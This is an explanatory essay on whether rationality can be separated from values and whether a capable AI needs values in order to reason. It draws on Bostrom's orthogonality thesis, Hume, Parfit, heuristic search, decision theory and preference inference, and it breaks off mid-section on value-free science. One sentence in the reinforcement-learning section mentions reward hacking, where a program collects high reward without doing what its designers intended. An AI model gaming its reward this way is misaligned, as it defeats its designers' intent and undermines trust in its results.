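# Can rationality be separated from values, and does a capable AI need values in order to reason?

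## What is being asked, and what do "rationality" and "values" mean?

Rationality is believing and acting for good reasons. Values are, roughly, whatever makes one thing count as better than another. Philosophers have long disagreed about how the two relate. Those in a tradition usually traced to David Hume hold that we use reason to find the means to ends our desires have already set. Their opponents hold that a person can be irrational in what she wants, as well as in how she pursues it.

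Artificial intelligence makes the problem practical. If skill at reasoning is independent of values, a very capable machine could have almost any goal, including a pointless or harmful one. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named this claim the orthogonality thesis, and *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) states it for "more or less any" level of intelligence and any final goal. The cyberneticist Francis Heylighen thinks that no such machine could cope with the real world. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) argues that possible lines of thought multiply so fast that a reasoner without values would never get through them.

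Whether the two men really disagree depends on what each means by his words, and "rationality" and "values" both cover several things.

### Rationality

Epistemic rationality is forming beliefs well in light of evidence and logic. Instrumental rationality is taking suitable means to one's ends. Way's *Instrumental Rationality* gives the example of someone who decides to give up smoking. It would be rational for her to stop buying cigarettes and spend less time around smokers, and irrational to do nothing.

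Philosophers have a more exact version. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) calls a person instrumentally incoherent if she intends an end, believes that she will achieve it only if she now intends a certain means, and does not intend that means. For example, a driver fails this test if she intends to reach an island and believes that she will get there only if she plans now to catch the one ferry, but does not plan to catch it. If there were two ferries, she could pass up one of them without failing. Whether the island is worth visiting does not affect the result.

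The same encyclopedia article describes a madman whose strongest desire is to set off a nuclear war, and who knows that pressing a certain button will do it. When he intends to press the button, his attitudes fit together perfectly. On a desire-based theory of reasons, he also ought to intend this. On a value-based theory, the ends a person has reason to pursue depend on what is valuable independently of his desires, so presumably he ought not to intend it. The political scientist Jon Elster drew a related distinction in 1983, according to *A Plea for Broad Rationality* (2016), a blog post about the psychologist Keith Stanovich's work. A thin theory of rationality covers only epistemic and instrumental rationality, while a broad theory also judges the goals.

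Bostrom avoids this dispute by writing about "intelligence", by which he means skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning in general. A reasoner is capable in this sense if it has a lot of this skill, whatever anyone thinks of its goals.

### A planner with every road and nowhere to go

Imagine a route-planning program that has an accurate map of every road in the country but no destination. It can give the exact distance between any two towns, but nothing makes one route better than another. It lacks a final goal, something to pursue for its own sake.

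Now someone types in a harbour town. An instrumental goal comes along with it, because the harbour lies across a river and every route there uses the same bridge. Getting to the bridge matters only because of the harbour; pick a destination on the near bank and the bridge drops out of the plan. (The harbour is final only as far as the program goes. The driver may want to catch a ship.)

A route-planning program that is given only a destination can't choose between a 35 km route and a 50 km route, since both get there. To choose, it needs a utility function, a rule that assigns each outcome a number showing how strongly an agent prefers it. If only distance matters, the utility of a trip can be minus its length, so the shorter route scores higher, at −35 against −50. A driver who hates tolls would want a function that also subtracts, say, 20 for each toll booth. If only the shorter route has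 a booth, it scores −55 and the program chooses the longer one.

So the program has a goal and can rank any two finished trips, but it has no indication of which way to set out. If every junction offers three ways on, ten junctions give 59,049 sequences of turns and twenty give about 3.5 billion. A well-written program can merge routes that arrive at the same town, which greatly reduces the search. But without a hint of direction, it must still search outward from the start on all sides, inland as well as towards the coast.

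Computer scientists call this kind of exploration search. A heuristic is a fallible shortcut that reduces the number of possibilities to examine. *A Formal Basis for the Heuristic Determination of Minimum Cost Paths* (Hart, Nilsson and Raphael, 1968) gives a classic one for road maps, based on the fact that no road between two cities is shorter than the straight line between them. For each city it reaches, the algorithm adds the road distance so far to the straight-line distance to the destination, and it explores the city with the lowest total next.

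Suppose one route to the harbour is 35 km long. A town inland is 20 km from the start by road and 30 km from the harbour by air. Any route through that town must be at least 50 km long, so the program can ignore it without examining the roads beyond the town. Hart and his co-authors proved, under mild assumptions, that their algorithm examines the smallest number of cities needed to guarantee the shortest route. Heuristics do not usually come with such a guarantee. This one does because the distance by air often underestimates the distance by road but never overestimates it.

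The planner could thus fall short in two ways. If it has no destination, it lacks an end. If it has a destination but no estimate of which places are closer to it, it lacks search guidance. Search guidance is any rule or estimate a reasoner uses to decide which possibilities to pursue, which to ignore and when to stop.

### Utility functions and value functions

In reinforcement learning, a branch of AI in which a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards, guidance often takes the form of a value function. Its name causes trouble, because it does a different job from a utility function. The value of a position s is the total reward that the program can still expect from there, given some way of choosing its moves:

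v(s) = E[r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + … | s]

Here r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards to come, and E stands for the expected, or average, total. (Many versions also give later rewards less weight.)

Suppose the planner receives a reward of −1 for every kilometre it drives. One road out of the starting town runs 10 km to Milltown, which is another 40 km from the harbour, so Milltown has a value of −40. Another road runs 15 km to Overton, which is 20 km from the harbour, so Overton has a value of −20. If the planner considers only the next reward, it drives to Milltown, because −10 is higher than −15. If it adds the value of the town at the end of each road, it compares −50 with −35 and drives to Overton.

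The utility function defines what counts as a good trip, and the value function predicts how much good or bad is still to come, so they are open to different kinds of error. If someone has entered Overton's value as −60, the entry is false, and we can confirm this by surveying the roads. But no survey of the roads could show that the driver should have cared about scenery instead of distance. Philosophers have long asked whether some other kind of argument could show this.

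The value function also depends on the penalties, since without them it would have nothing to predict and every town would score zero. The penalties don't depend on the value function, because the penalty per kilometre is defined before the program has estimated anything.

Even specialists use the terms loosely. Heylighen describes reward hacking, in which a program collects high reward without doing what its designers intended, as exploiting loopholes in the "value function". In standard reinforcement learning terminology, those loopholes are in the reward function, which states the objective.

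### What people mean by "values"

At least four things go by the name, and the planner can illustrate each.

Final ends are what an agent pursues for its own sake, like the harbour.

Standards for good belief are rules for when to accept a claim. Suppose two drivers tell a navigation program that a bridge is closed, and another says that she has just crossed it. The program needs a threshold for how much evidence it takes to remove the bridge from its map. A low threshold leads to needless detours, and a high one sends cars to a closed bridge. Someone has to set the threshold, and could do so without a particular destination in mind.

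Estimates that guide a search, such as the airline distance or the value of Overton, rate unfinished routes by their promise.

Moral values concern how to treat others, for example whether to send lorries past a school as the children come out. Heylighen observes that people commonly mean moral values when they say "values", and then sets out a wider definition of his own.

If a bank robber types in the address of his hideout, the planner still has a destination, a carefully kept map and an excellent estimate of distance, and it will get him there as efficiently as it would get an ambulance to a patient. So showing that a reasoner needs ends, standards of belief or search guidance does not show that it needs moral values. This distinction is easier to miss in a long argument.

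Heylighen defines values as "systematic preferences", criteria that rate some options above others. This definition covers both moral principles and straight-line distances. He then argues that searching an enormous space requires estimating at each step whether it leads in the right direction, and he calls whatever supplies the estimate a value system. This is a good argument that search needs guidance, but he goes on to conclude that large language models, the programs behind chatbots, will "by default give ethical answers".

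His argument depends on a separate premise, that people mostly write what their readers will find morally acceptable, so a model that has learned to continue human text will tend to continue it acceptably. That may well be true, but it is a claim about the texts. The size of the search space doesn't support it, since a chess program also faces an enormous search and its estimate of which side is better involves no ethics.

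Guiding a program toward a goal also doesn't make that goal the program's own. The airline distance favours towns near the harbour only because the driver chose the harbour as her destination. If she types in another town, the same formula ranks the towns by their distance to that one instead. Heylighen makes this distinction when he calls language models "allotelic", meaning that they can form goals only in the service of a goal that a user has given them.

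### Two questions and four answers

One question is whether rationality can in principle be distinguished from values, or whether being rational already involves valuing some things over others. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason*, Wallace and Kiesewetter (2024) ask whether the norms of practical reasoning help people to reflect critically on their ends or are "exclusively instrumental". Even purely instrumental norms might either require an agent to have some end or dictate which one. The route planner needs a destination, but any destination will do, so it satisfies only the weaker requirement.

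The other question is about practice. Can a capable reasoner, with limited time and memory, do without values?

Whether rationality can be separated from values in principle does not settle whether an AI needs values to reason in practice. The programmer of a route planner can keep the road map and the distance estimate in separate files and delete the estimate without changing the map, so the two are plainly distinct. But without the estimate, the planner becomes uselessly slow on a large enough map. Heylighen comes close to the view that values, in the sense of search guidance, are *distinct but needed*. He allows that treating knowledge and values as independent is convenient for mathematical modelling, but calls the assumption "biologically, psychologically and practically highly unrealistic".

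Bostrom holds that values are *distinct and dispensable* if "values" means moral values. He writes that an artificial mind need not care about any of the things that evolved creatures care about, and that its sole fundamental goal could be to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines. This is not his position if "values" means final ends, because every agent he describes has one. If "values" means guidance for search, they are distinct and dispensable in small problems, since a computer can examine every road between thirty towns without a heuristic.

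In *Intelligence Entails Ethics*, a post on a personal blog, Morari (2026) considers moral values *neither distinct nor dispensable*. He calls the paperclip maximiser, an imagined machine whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, a logical contradiction. One of his premises is the definition of intelligence as goal-directed behaviour, which comes from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and animals. This definition makes having a goal part of being intelligent, but making paperclips is a goal, so the definition alone cannot rule the machine out. The ethics has to come from his other premises. One of these is the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby's law of requisite variety, which holds, roughly, that a controller needs as great a range of responses as there are disturbances to counter, and which does not refer to ethics either.

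The remaining combination, *not distinct but dispensable*, is consistent, as Bostrom shows with a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man cares about his future pains and pleasures in the ordinary way, except that he doesn't care about any that will happen on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest ache on Wednesday. Parfit holds that this preference is irrational in itself. If so, full rationality includes caring about the right things. Yet the man could be an excellent planner who schedules all his painful operations for Tuesdays. Bostrom takes no position on whether Parfit is right. His argument requires only that the man could be intelligent even if he is irrational.

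## Does reason only serve ends that we already have?

Parfit thinks that a man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays has an irrational preference, however well he plans around it. Instrumentalists about reason disagree, because they think we can use reason to find means to our final ends, which are the "values" in dispute here, but not to set or criticise those ends. They would call the man's preference strange but not mistaken, even though it often leaves him in pain.

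The philosopher Bertrand Russell gives one of the plainest statements of instrumentalism in *Human Society in Ethics and Politics* (1954). Replying to critics who said he overestimated reason, he writes that reason is "the choice of the right means to an end that you wish to achieve" and has nothing to do with the choice of ends. If he wants to fly to New York, he uses reason to choose a plane going there rather than to Constantinople, but reason doesn't make him want to go. He writes that only desires, emotions and passions cause action, and that a person with a burning passion may choose her means very well. His example is the Count of Monte Cristo, the hero of a nineteenth-century novel, who spends years on an elaborate revenge. Russell denies that the count's aims were irrational, because he considers an aim irrational only if nobody could achieve it.

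Herbert Simon, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on how organisations make decisions, held the same view. In *Reason in Human Affairs* (1983), he wrote that reason is "wholly instrumental" and can at best tell us how to get somewhere, never where to go (quoted in a blog post by Smus).

These are statements of the view more than arguments for it. Russell quotes David Hume's claim that reason is and ought only to be "the slave of the passions" and says he fully agrees with it, so Hume is the place to look for an argument.

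### Hume's argument

Hume, in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), sets out to prove that reason alone never moves anyone to act and never opposes a passion. By "passions" he means desires and emotions in general, including mild ones such as kindness to children. Millgram (1995), in *Was Hume a Humean?*, finds two arguments in the text. With a single run of numbers, they go roughly like this:

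1. All reasoning is either demonstrative, as in mathematics, or probable, which means that it concerns causes and other matters of fact.
2. Demonstrative reasoning alone never moves us to act.
3. Reasoning about causes and effects never moves us unless we already care about one of them.
4. So reason alone never moves us to act (from 1, 2 and 3).
5. A passion does not represent anything.
6. Only something that represents can be true or false.
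7. Reason deals only with truth and falsehood.
8. So no passion can be contrary to reason (from 5, 6 and 7).

Hume illustrates premise 2 with a merchant who adds up his accounts. He wants the sum in order to know what he needs to pay his debts, so the arithmetic only helps him to judge causes and effects. Premise 3 covers those judgements. A woman may know that a road leads to a village, but if she cares about neither, she will stay where she is.

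Premise 5 is the odd one. Hume writes that when he is angry, his anger doesn't refer to anything else, any more than his being thirsty or over five feet tall does. A map can put a river in the wrong place because it depicts the land, but thirst can't get anything wrong because it doesn't depict anything.

Hume links the two arguments by claiming that only an impulse can hold back another impulse. Reason produces no impulses, so it cannot hold back a passion. When someone seems to master her temper by reason, a calm passion, such as a general desire for her own good, has overcome a violent one. We mistake the calm passion for reason because we barely feel either one.

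Hume concludes that a man who would rather see the whole world destroyed than have his finger scratched is not going against reason. He allows that people call a passion unreasonable when it rests on a belief in something that doesn't exist, or when someone acting on it chooses means that won't work. But he says that, strictly speaking, the mistake in both cases is in the belief.

Critics have mostly gone for premises 1 and 7. Millgram thinks that premise 1 begs the question. Anyone who believes in practical reasoning, meaning reasoning that ends in a decision or a desire, will count it as a third kind, alongside mathematics and causal inference. He finds the same fault in premise 7, which excludes practical reasoning by definition. He also questions premise 5, since real emotions seem both to respond to the world and to move us. Fear of a barking dog makes you back away, and it is misplaced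 if the dog is behind a fence. (Hume would put the error in your belief that the dog can reach you.)

In *Hume's Reasons*, Zimmerman (2007) defends Hume against the charge of begging the question. On his reading, Hume starts from the function of reason, which is to represent things accurately, and argues that a faculty with that function can't produce action on its own. But Zimmerman denies that reason's inability to produce action settles whether we can judge actions as reasonable or unreasonable.

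### Was Hume an instrumentalist?

Philosophers often use "Humean" and "instrumentalist" as synonyms, but Millgram argues that the *Treatise* rules instrumentalism out. An instrumentalist thinks that someone who wants an end and sees what it takes is irrational if she does not come to want the means. But wanting the means is itself a passion, so by line 8 its absence can't be contrary to reason either. Millgram imagines wanting a persimmon and concluding that he can have one by reaching up to the top of the refrigerator. He has no competing desire, yet he still doesn't want to fetch it. On Hume's account he has made no mistake, and that most people would fetch the fruit is only a fact about human psychology.

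So Russell can't keep both Hume's argument and his own definition of reason. Suppose a traveller wants to be in New York and knowingly boards the plane to Constantinople. Russell must call this unreasonable because the traveller has chosen the wrong means to his end, but Hume can't fault him, because he has no false belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a starker case from the philosopher John Broome. A hotel guest knows that the building is on fire and that the window is the only way out, and he intends to live, yet he sits on the windowsill singing until he burns to death. If he is irrational, as he surely seems to be, premise 7 is false, because reason requires more than getting the facts right.

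Millgram traces Hume's acceptance of this conclusion to a theory of the mind that few people now defend. In the *Treatise*, thoughts are something like pictures, which represent things by resembling them. You can't mark a picture of a landscape as a belief by writing "belief" across the sky, because then it depicts a landscape with writing in the sky. Thoughts with the same content can therefore differ only in how vivid they are, so Hume ranks thoughts by vividness, with memories above beliefs and beliefs above imaginings. Desires have no place on this scale, since making a belief more vivid doesn't turn it into a desire. Hume therefore treats desires as a separate kind of state that depicts nothing, which is premise 5. Millgram concludes that anyone who rejects the picture theory can't use the arguments that depend on it.

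Tasset (2025), in *Humean Rationality*, thinks that Hume was neither a sceptic nor a pure instrumentalist. He argues against the political philosopher John Rawls, who held that Hume only describes how people fit means to ends and offers no standard for judging the ends. Tasset finds a standard in Hume's "judicious spectator", an impartial observer whose approval or disapproval serves as a test of moral judgements. He admits that it is hard to tell from the texts whether Hume accepted even instrumental reason. Piper (1988), in *Hume on Rational Final Ends*, examined an earlier attempt to find such a standard in Hume, based on the calm passions and the "steady and general view" from which we correct our biases. She concluded that Hume meant it literally when he wrote that reason can't judge final ends.

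Piper has the stronger argument here, at least for the passage about the will. In that passage, Hume lists benevolence and the general appetite for good among the calm passions that people mistake for reason, so the feelings of an impartial observer would presumably be calm passions too. Those feelings would give Hume a standard for judging ends, but by his own definition it would not be a standard of reason.

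Either way, Hume's second argument proves too much for Russell's purposes. If it works, it abolishes the demand to take the means along with everything else. An instrumentalist needs some other ground for holding that reason governs means and stops there. (Bostrom, who also draws on Hume, needs only the claim about motivation in line 4.)

### Why stop at means?

James Dreier offers one, which the Stanford Encyclopedia article explains using a puzzle by Lewis Carroll. In Carroll's dialogue, a tortoise accepts the premises of a valid argument but refuses to draw the conclusion. Achilles adds the premise that if those premises are true, so is the conclusion. The tortoise accepts that too and still won't draw the conclusion. No number of extra premises will help, because he lacks the disposition to infer anything from them.

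If someone never takes the means to her ends, giving her the further end of doing what instrumental rationality requires won't help, because she won't take the means to that end either. Dreier infers that nobody can respond to reasons for action without accepting instrumental rationality, and that the only ultimate reasons are therefore instrumental ones. The first claim is persuasive, but the second doesn't follow from it, as the encyclopedia article points out. We could need instrumental rationality to respond to any reason, even if some ultimate reasons aren't instrumental.

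A principle that only passes reasons along from ends to means also cannot give us a reason to pursue any end. If it were the only principle of practical reason, we would have no reason to take the means either.

In a 1997 paper, Christine Korsgaard bases her objection on the difference between wanting an end and willing it. Plenty of people want an expensive car but won't take a job that would pay for one, and they aren't irrational. Someone who wills an end has committed herself to bringing it about, which is why the demand to take the means applies to her. But to do this, Korsgaard argues, she must think the end is good in some way and believe there is a reason to pursue it. So "take the means to your ends" binds only a person who already regards her ends as worth pursuing, and a theory that leaves out worth can't explain why it binds anyone. If she is right, Hume's premise 7 is false,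 because a person can fail to live up to a commitment without believing anything false.

R. Jay Wallace replies that people sometimes pursue ends in which they see nothing good. A smoker who has resolved to quit may set out to buy cigarettes while thinking the trip worthless. If she knows that the shop takes only cash and doesn't bother to bring any, she is instrumentally irrational about an end she doesn't endorse. Korsgaard also argues that if timidity, idleness or depression always stops someone from pursuing their ends, that person never really wills anything. Critics answer that this gives a person a reason not to fail every time, but not a reason to succeed on a particular occasion.

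Even if Korsgaard is right, her condition is easy to meet. The madman who intends to press the button may think that a nuclear war is worth having, and if he does, he is as committed to his end as any doctor is to hers. This part of Korsgaard's argument therefore shows at most that an agent must value something. She follows Kant in thinking that rationality also requires us to act morally, but she needs a further argument for that.

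Finlay, in *Against All Reason?*, takes the opposite way out. He agrees that people who trace every "ought" to desire can't consistently treat "take the means" as a command of pure reason, and he advises them to drop it. A genuine command of reason, he argues, must be possible to violate and reasonable to expect of anyone. He then tries to formulate one:

- "Take the means to whatever you desire" would demand superhuman feats, as well as steps that the agent has never heard of.
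- "Take the means that you believe necessary and within your power" would tell a man to steal a sapphire ring, if that were the only way to get one for his wife.
- "Take those means or stop desiring the end" is better. But suppose someone values world peace and believes that only the slaughter of half the world's population would achieve it. She isn't irrational if she goes on valuing peace and does nothing.

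So the rule that we should take the steps necessary for our ends has to apply only to ends that we will, not to everything we desire. Finlay thinks nobody can break the rule once it is limited in this way, because a person who won't take a step that she believes necessary doesn't really will the end.

This makes Humeans consistent, but it gives an awkward account of the hotel fire. Finlay has to say that the guest on the windowsill no longer wills to live. That may be true of a man who sings, but it is harder to believe of someone who is desperate to get out but paralysed by grief or panic.

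### Pain on a future Tuesday

Korsgaard and Finlay's dispute about the link between ends and means leaves open whether an end can be irrational in itself. Piper lists some ends that seem irrational. Rawls imagined a man who wants nothing more than to count blades of grass. The billionaire Howard Hughes spent his last years drugged in a dark, dirty room, watching old films and avoiding all human contact. Such cases prove little, because we can easily suspect that the person is ill, has a false belief or is neglecting some other desire. Parfit designed an example in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) to exclude these possibilities.

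Parfit's man knows that agony on a Tuesday will hurt as much as agony on any other day, and that he will be the one in pain. He has no superstitions about Tuesdays. When Tuesday comes he hates the pain as much as anyone would, but he never cares about it in advance. So he isn't unreasonable in either of the loose senses that Hume allows. Parfit objects that "it will be on a Tuesday" is no reason at all to care less about agony. If Parfit is right, we have another reason to doubt premise 7, because someone can respond badly to a fact that he has understood perfectly.

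Sharon Street defended the man in a 2009 paper, *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference*. She thinks that what a person has reason to do depends on what that person values, so a thoroughly coherent person with bizarre values has bizarre reasons. In her view, we feel that the man must be making a mistake because we imagine someone much like ourselves with one peculiar quirk. An ordinary person who talked like this would be confused, or would change his mind by Monday night. When we imagine in detail a man who is not confused and never wavers, he looks very alien, and it is no longer obvious what his mistake is.

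The case also raises a problem that an instrumentalist can recognise. Suppose that on Monday the man books an operation without anaesthetic for Tuesday, to avoid a mild ache on Wednesday. On Tuesday morning he would pay almost anything to get out of it. If he pays £500 to cancel, he still has the ache on Wednesday, and he has lost £500 that he would have kept by never booking. That is a waste by both his Monday and his Tuesday preferences. He can prevent it by making a booking that he can't cancel, but then he serves the ends he has on Monday at the expense of those he will have on Tuesday. An instrumentalist needs an extra rule for deciding which ends should prevail, but Parfit doesn't, because on his view the agony counts on both days.

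Neither side has an argument that the other must accept. Parfit relies on the judgement that agony matters whenever it comes, and Street can explain why we would make that judgement even if it didn't hold for everyone. But an instrumentalist has to accept that a fully coherent version of this man is making no mistake, which is harder to believe than most of Hume's premises.

### What would a good holiday be?

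Few people have ends as sharply defined as that man's. Most want something vaguer, such as an interesting career or a good holiday, and have to work out what that would be. Philosophers call this kind of reasoning specification. Aurel Kolnai treated it as central to practical thinking in his essay *Deliberation Is of Ends*. David Wiggins argued in the 1970s that when a want is vague, the hard part is seeing what would count as satisfying it, and the search for means comes afterwards. Henry Richardson developed the idea in a 1994 book.

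Sylvan's *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality* adapts an example of Richardson's. A diner wants something light and vegetarian, sees that the only such dish on the menu is a salad, thinks it would be very nice, and decides to have it. Her eating the salad is the same event as her eating something light and vegetarian, so she doesn't eat the salad as a means to a further event.

A longer example shows how much specification can add to a vague end. Ana has a free week in June, £900 and a wish for a good holiday. She first considers a beach, but remembers that she was restless by Wednesday on her last beach holiday, so rest alone won't do. She then plans a tour of five cities in seven days, but dreads it because she would come home more tired than she left. She decides that a good holiday this year means staying in one place, with long walks in the morning and rest in the afternoon. Then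 her brother mentions that he will be on his own that week. Ana thinks about how seldom they see each other and comes to see his company as part of a good holiday, even though he will slow down her walks. Her end is now definite enough for ordinary means-end reasoning, and she can look for a two-bedroom cottage near a station for less than £900.

If specification is a kind of reasoning, premise 1 is false, because working out what counts as a good holiday is neither mathematics nor causal inference. An instrumentalist can reply that Ana was consulting desires she already had, for rest, novelty and company, and predicting which week would best satisfy them. Piper notes that Hume allowed for something similar when he wrote that reason can excite a passion by informing us that a suitable object for it exists.

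This reply works well for the beach and the five cities, where Ana learned what each week would be like, but less well for her brother. Before he wrote, she may have had no settled view about how much of his company was worth an hour's walking, in which case there was no stronger desire for her to discover. It is natural to say that she was reasoning about her ends if she asked herself which mattered more and reached an answer she could defend, but not if she felt a tug of guilt and gave in to it.

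Specification counts against the idea that our ends are complete before we start to reason, but it does much less to show that we can criticise an end from outside. Ana never asked whether a good holiday was worth having, and she tested each refinement against something else she cared about. The man who cares only about counting grass could use the same method to decide which lawn to start with, but he has no other end to test his own against.

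Some actions are hard to describe as means to any result. In *Economy and Society*, the sociologist Max Weber distinguished instrumentally rational action from value-rational action. In the first, a person uses her expectations about things and other people to weigh her ends, the means and the side effects against one another. In the second, she acts from a conscious belief that behaving in a certain way is right, beautiful or a religious duty, whatever the result. A witness who tells the truth in court, knowing that it will ruin her and change nothing, is value-rational. She has thought out what her principle demands, so she isn't acting from habit or a burst of feeling, which Weber treated as separate types. Sylvan gives a more everyday example in which you knock before entering someone's room because that is what respecting their privacy is, not to bring about more respect for privacy.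 An instrumentalist can still say that the witness has truthfulness as a final end. But then an "end" need not be a result to be reached, as the destination was for Russell's traveller. Weber did not think that science could establish which values anyone should hold.

### What an instrumentalist must grant

Under Russell's definition, reason can still have a good deal of influence over ends. He describes people who wish to spend more than their income and yet remain solvent, and who hate the friends who point out the arithmetic. If they bring in £2,500 a month and spend £3,000, they will be £6,000 in debt after a year. No means can achieve both ends, so an instrumentalist has to call it unreasonable to keep pursuing both. The same goes for wanting to get drunk tonight and to be at one's sharpest tomorrow morning. Coherence requires giving up one of the two desires but doesn't determine which.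 To choose between them, an instrumentalist can only appeal to which desire is stronger or fits better with the person's other desires.

An instrumentalist must also grant that we should correct desires that rest on false beliefs. In Hume's example, he wants a fruit because he expects it to taste excellent, but "whenever you convince me of my mistake, my longing ceases". *An Exercise for Sharpening One's Thinking* (IWP Books, 2022) reprints Simon's proposal to read Hitler's *Mein Kampf* analytically, as though preparing for a debate. Simon expected most readers to dispute many of Hitler's "facts", above all his allegations about Jews and Marxists. As far as Hitler's hatred rests on those allegations, a critic can undermine it by showing that they are false, without any theory of final ends. If some hatred remains after every false belief has been corrected, an instrumentalist can condemn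 and fight it, but can't call it an error of reasoning.

Russell gives an example of a false belief that lets someone keep two conflicting desires. A schoolmaster enjoys caning boys and also wants to think of himself as benevolent, so he persuades himself that caning reforms them. A psychiatrist tells him that it doesn't reform some boys. If the schoolmaster accepts this, he can no longer cane those boys and think himself kind. Russell expects him to fly into a rage instead and accuse the psychiatrist of being coldly intellectual. He would then keep both desires by ignoring the evidence, and we would be criticizing how he forms his beliefs. Whether standards for belief are themselves a kind of value is a separate question.

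## Can beliefs be rational without any values?

Russell's schoolmaster believes that caning reforms boys because he wants to go on caning them. Most of us would say that his wishes shouldn't influence his beliefs. Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice, separates beliefs from wishes by using separate measures for each, with probabilities for how likely an agent thinks things are and utilities for how much she wants them.

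### Beliefs and wants as separate numbers

To compare two acts, the agent works out the expected utility of each:

EU(a) = p(s₁) × u(a, s₁) + p(s₂) × u(a, s₂) + …

Here s₁, s₂ and so on are the ways the world might turn out, p(s) is the probability she gives to each, and u(a, s) is the utility of the outcome of act a in s.

Maya is planning a party and thinks there is a 30% chance of rain. A garden party is worth 10 to her if it stays dry and −10 if it rains, and an indoor party is worth 3 either way. The garden party's expected value is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4, so she chooses the garden. If the chance of rain rises to 60%, the expected value falls to −2 and she moves the party indoors, though she wants the same things as before. She would also move it indoors if the chance of rain stayed at 30% but a frail uncle was coming, making a wet garden party worth −20 and lowering the expected value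 to 1. His coming would make rain worse for her, but it would give her no reason to think rain more likely.

In *Truth and Probability* (1926), the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey worked out how to use a person's choices to measure both how strongly she believes things and how much she values them. As *Ramsey's Representation Theorem* explains, he first looks for a proposition that doesn't matter to the person in itself and that she thinks is as likely to be true as false. A coin landing heads will do if she doesn't mind which side her prize is on. Suppose a weekend in Paris is worth 100 to Maya and no prize is worth 0. If she likes a dinner out exactly as much as a ticket that gives her the weekend on heads and nothing on tails, the dinner is worth 50. If she likes a theatre trip exactly as much as a ticket that gives her the weekend on heads and the dinner on tails, the theatre trip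 is worth 75. To measure one of her beliefs, we can then offer her the weekend if a certain horse wins and nothing if it loses. If she likes this offer exactly as much as the theatre trip, she thinks the horse has a 75% chance of winning.

The statistician Leonard Savage gave the best-known general result in 1954. He listed conditions that a coherent person's preferences should meet. One is that if two acts have the same result in some circumstance, that circumstance should not affect the choice between them. In his representation theorem, he proved that anyone who meets all the conditions chooses as though she were maximising expected utility. Only one set of probabilities and one set of utilities fit her choices, though the zero and unit of the utility scale can be chosen freely, as they can for temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit.

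The theorem is about how we can describe her choices, and it doesn't establish that she stores two sets of numbers in her head. The claim that only one set of probabilities fits also depends on assuming that a prize is worth the same to her whatever else happens.

### When money is worth more in the rain

Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (1990), in *State-Dependent Utilities*, examined what happens without that assumption. Suppose Ines thinks rain is 50% likely. She needs a taxi home only if it rains, so a pound is worth twice as much to her in that case. Ruth thinks rain is two-thirds likely, and a pound is worth the same to her in any weather.

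Someone offers each of them a bet that pays £10 if it rains and costs £15 if it doesn't.

- Ines: ½ × 2 × 10 − ½ × 1 × 15 = 2.5
- Ruth: ⅔ × 10 − ⅓ × 15 ≈ 1.7

Both accept. If the possible loss rises to £25, Ines gets −2.5 and Ruth about −1.7, and both refuse. They will agree about every such bet, because each accepts whenever twice the possible winnings exceeds the possible loss. The calculation uses only the product of probability and utility, so we can raise one and lower the other without changing any choice. Savage's method would assign both women a belief of two-thirds, which is wrong for Ines.

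Yet the women do differ. If it rains on half of all days like this one, Ines has an accurate belief and Ruth doesn't. If a forecaster they both trust says the chance is exactly 50%, Ines will keep betting as before, but Ruth will no longer risk £15 to win £10.

This test works only if we assume that both women respond sensibly to the forecast. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask what an observer could learn without assuming anything about how well a person reasons. They study inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine tries to infer what people want from what they do. They divide a person into a reward function, which is what she wants, and a "planner", which turns her wants into actions and includes her biases and mistakes. To give the observer the best chance, they assume he already knows exactly what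 she would do in any situation.

Take a chess player who hates to give up her bishops and often loses. Armstrong mentions a program like this in the discussion under his blog post *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*. It may want to keep its bishops, or it may want to win and overrate them. Less sensible accounts fit the player equally well:

- She wants to make exactly the moves she makes, and she plans perfectly.
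- She wants to avoid exactly those moves, and her planning is perfectly perverse.
- She wants nothing, and her planner would produce those moves whatever she wanted.

All of these predict the same games, so watching her play more chess will not rule any of them out. More generally, for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour when given that reward function.

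Scientists who have several theories that fit the data usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the description. The absurd accounts do very well on this measure. Given a program that plays the woman's moves, it takes only a few more lines to add "and she wants precisely this". Simplicity can't even distinguish her goals from their exact opposites, because reversing both the goals and the planner adds almost nothing to the program. A believable account probably takes more lines, since it has to record how much she overrates bishops and when. The authors argue for this last step but do not prove it. They point to anchoring, a bias in which an irrelevant number, such as the last digits of someone's social security number, changes what she will pay for goods. Knowing that the bias exists doesn't tell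 us why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. (How long a program is also depends on the programming language, so the result holds only for languages that are reasonable in a sense that they define.)

They conclude that the observer must bring "normative assumptions" that no amount of observation could supply. A reader of the blog post suggests a modest one, that people learn from repetition. For example, a toddler offered a cupcake and a cricket might eat the cricket and cry the first time, but by the fiftieth time reliably eat the cupcake and smile. If we assume he has been learning, we can infer that he prefers the cupcake.

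None of this shows that values and reasoning are the same thing. They can be separate even when behaviour doesn't reveal what each contributed. Someone who watches a car arrive at the wrong harbour can't tell whether the route planner had a bad map or a different destination, but he could find out by opening the map and destination files. A brain may not contain anything like these two files. Another reader of the post asks why a machine that simply presses one button or another should have values, when nobody asks what a retractable pen wants. That doubt is fair for some agents, but supporting it requires evidence about how they work inside, which neither result provides.

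### How sure is sure enough?

Ines can therefore keep her estimate of rain separate from her need for a taxi. But forming the estimate might itself involve values, and philosophers of science have argued about this for most of a century. Douglas describes in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science* how they used to distinguish the context of discovery, in which scientists come up with ideas, from the context of justification, in which they test them. They accepted that values could influence discovery but held that justification should rest only on reason and evidence.

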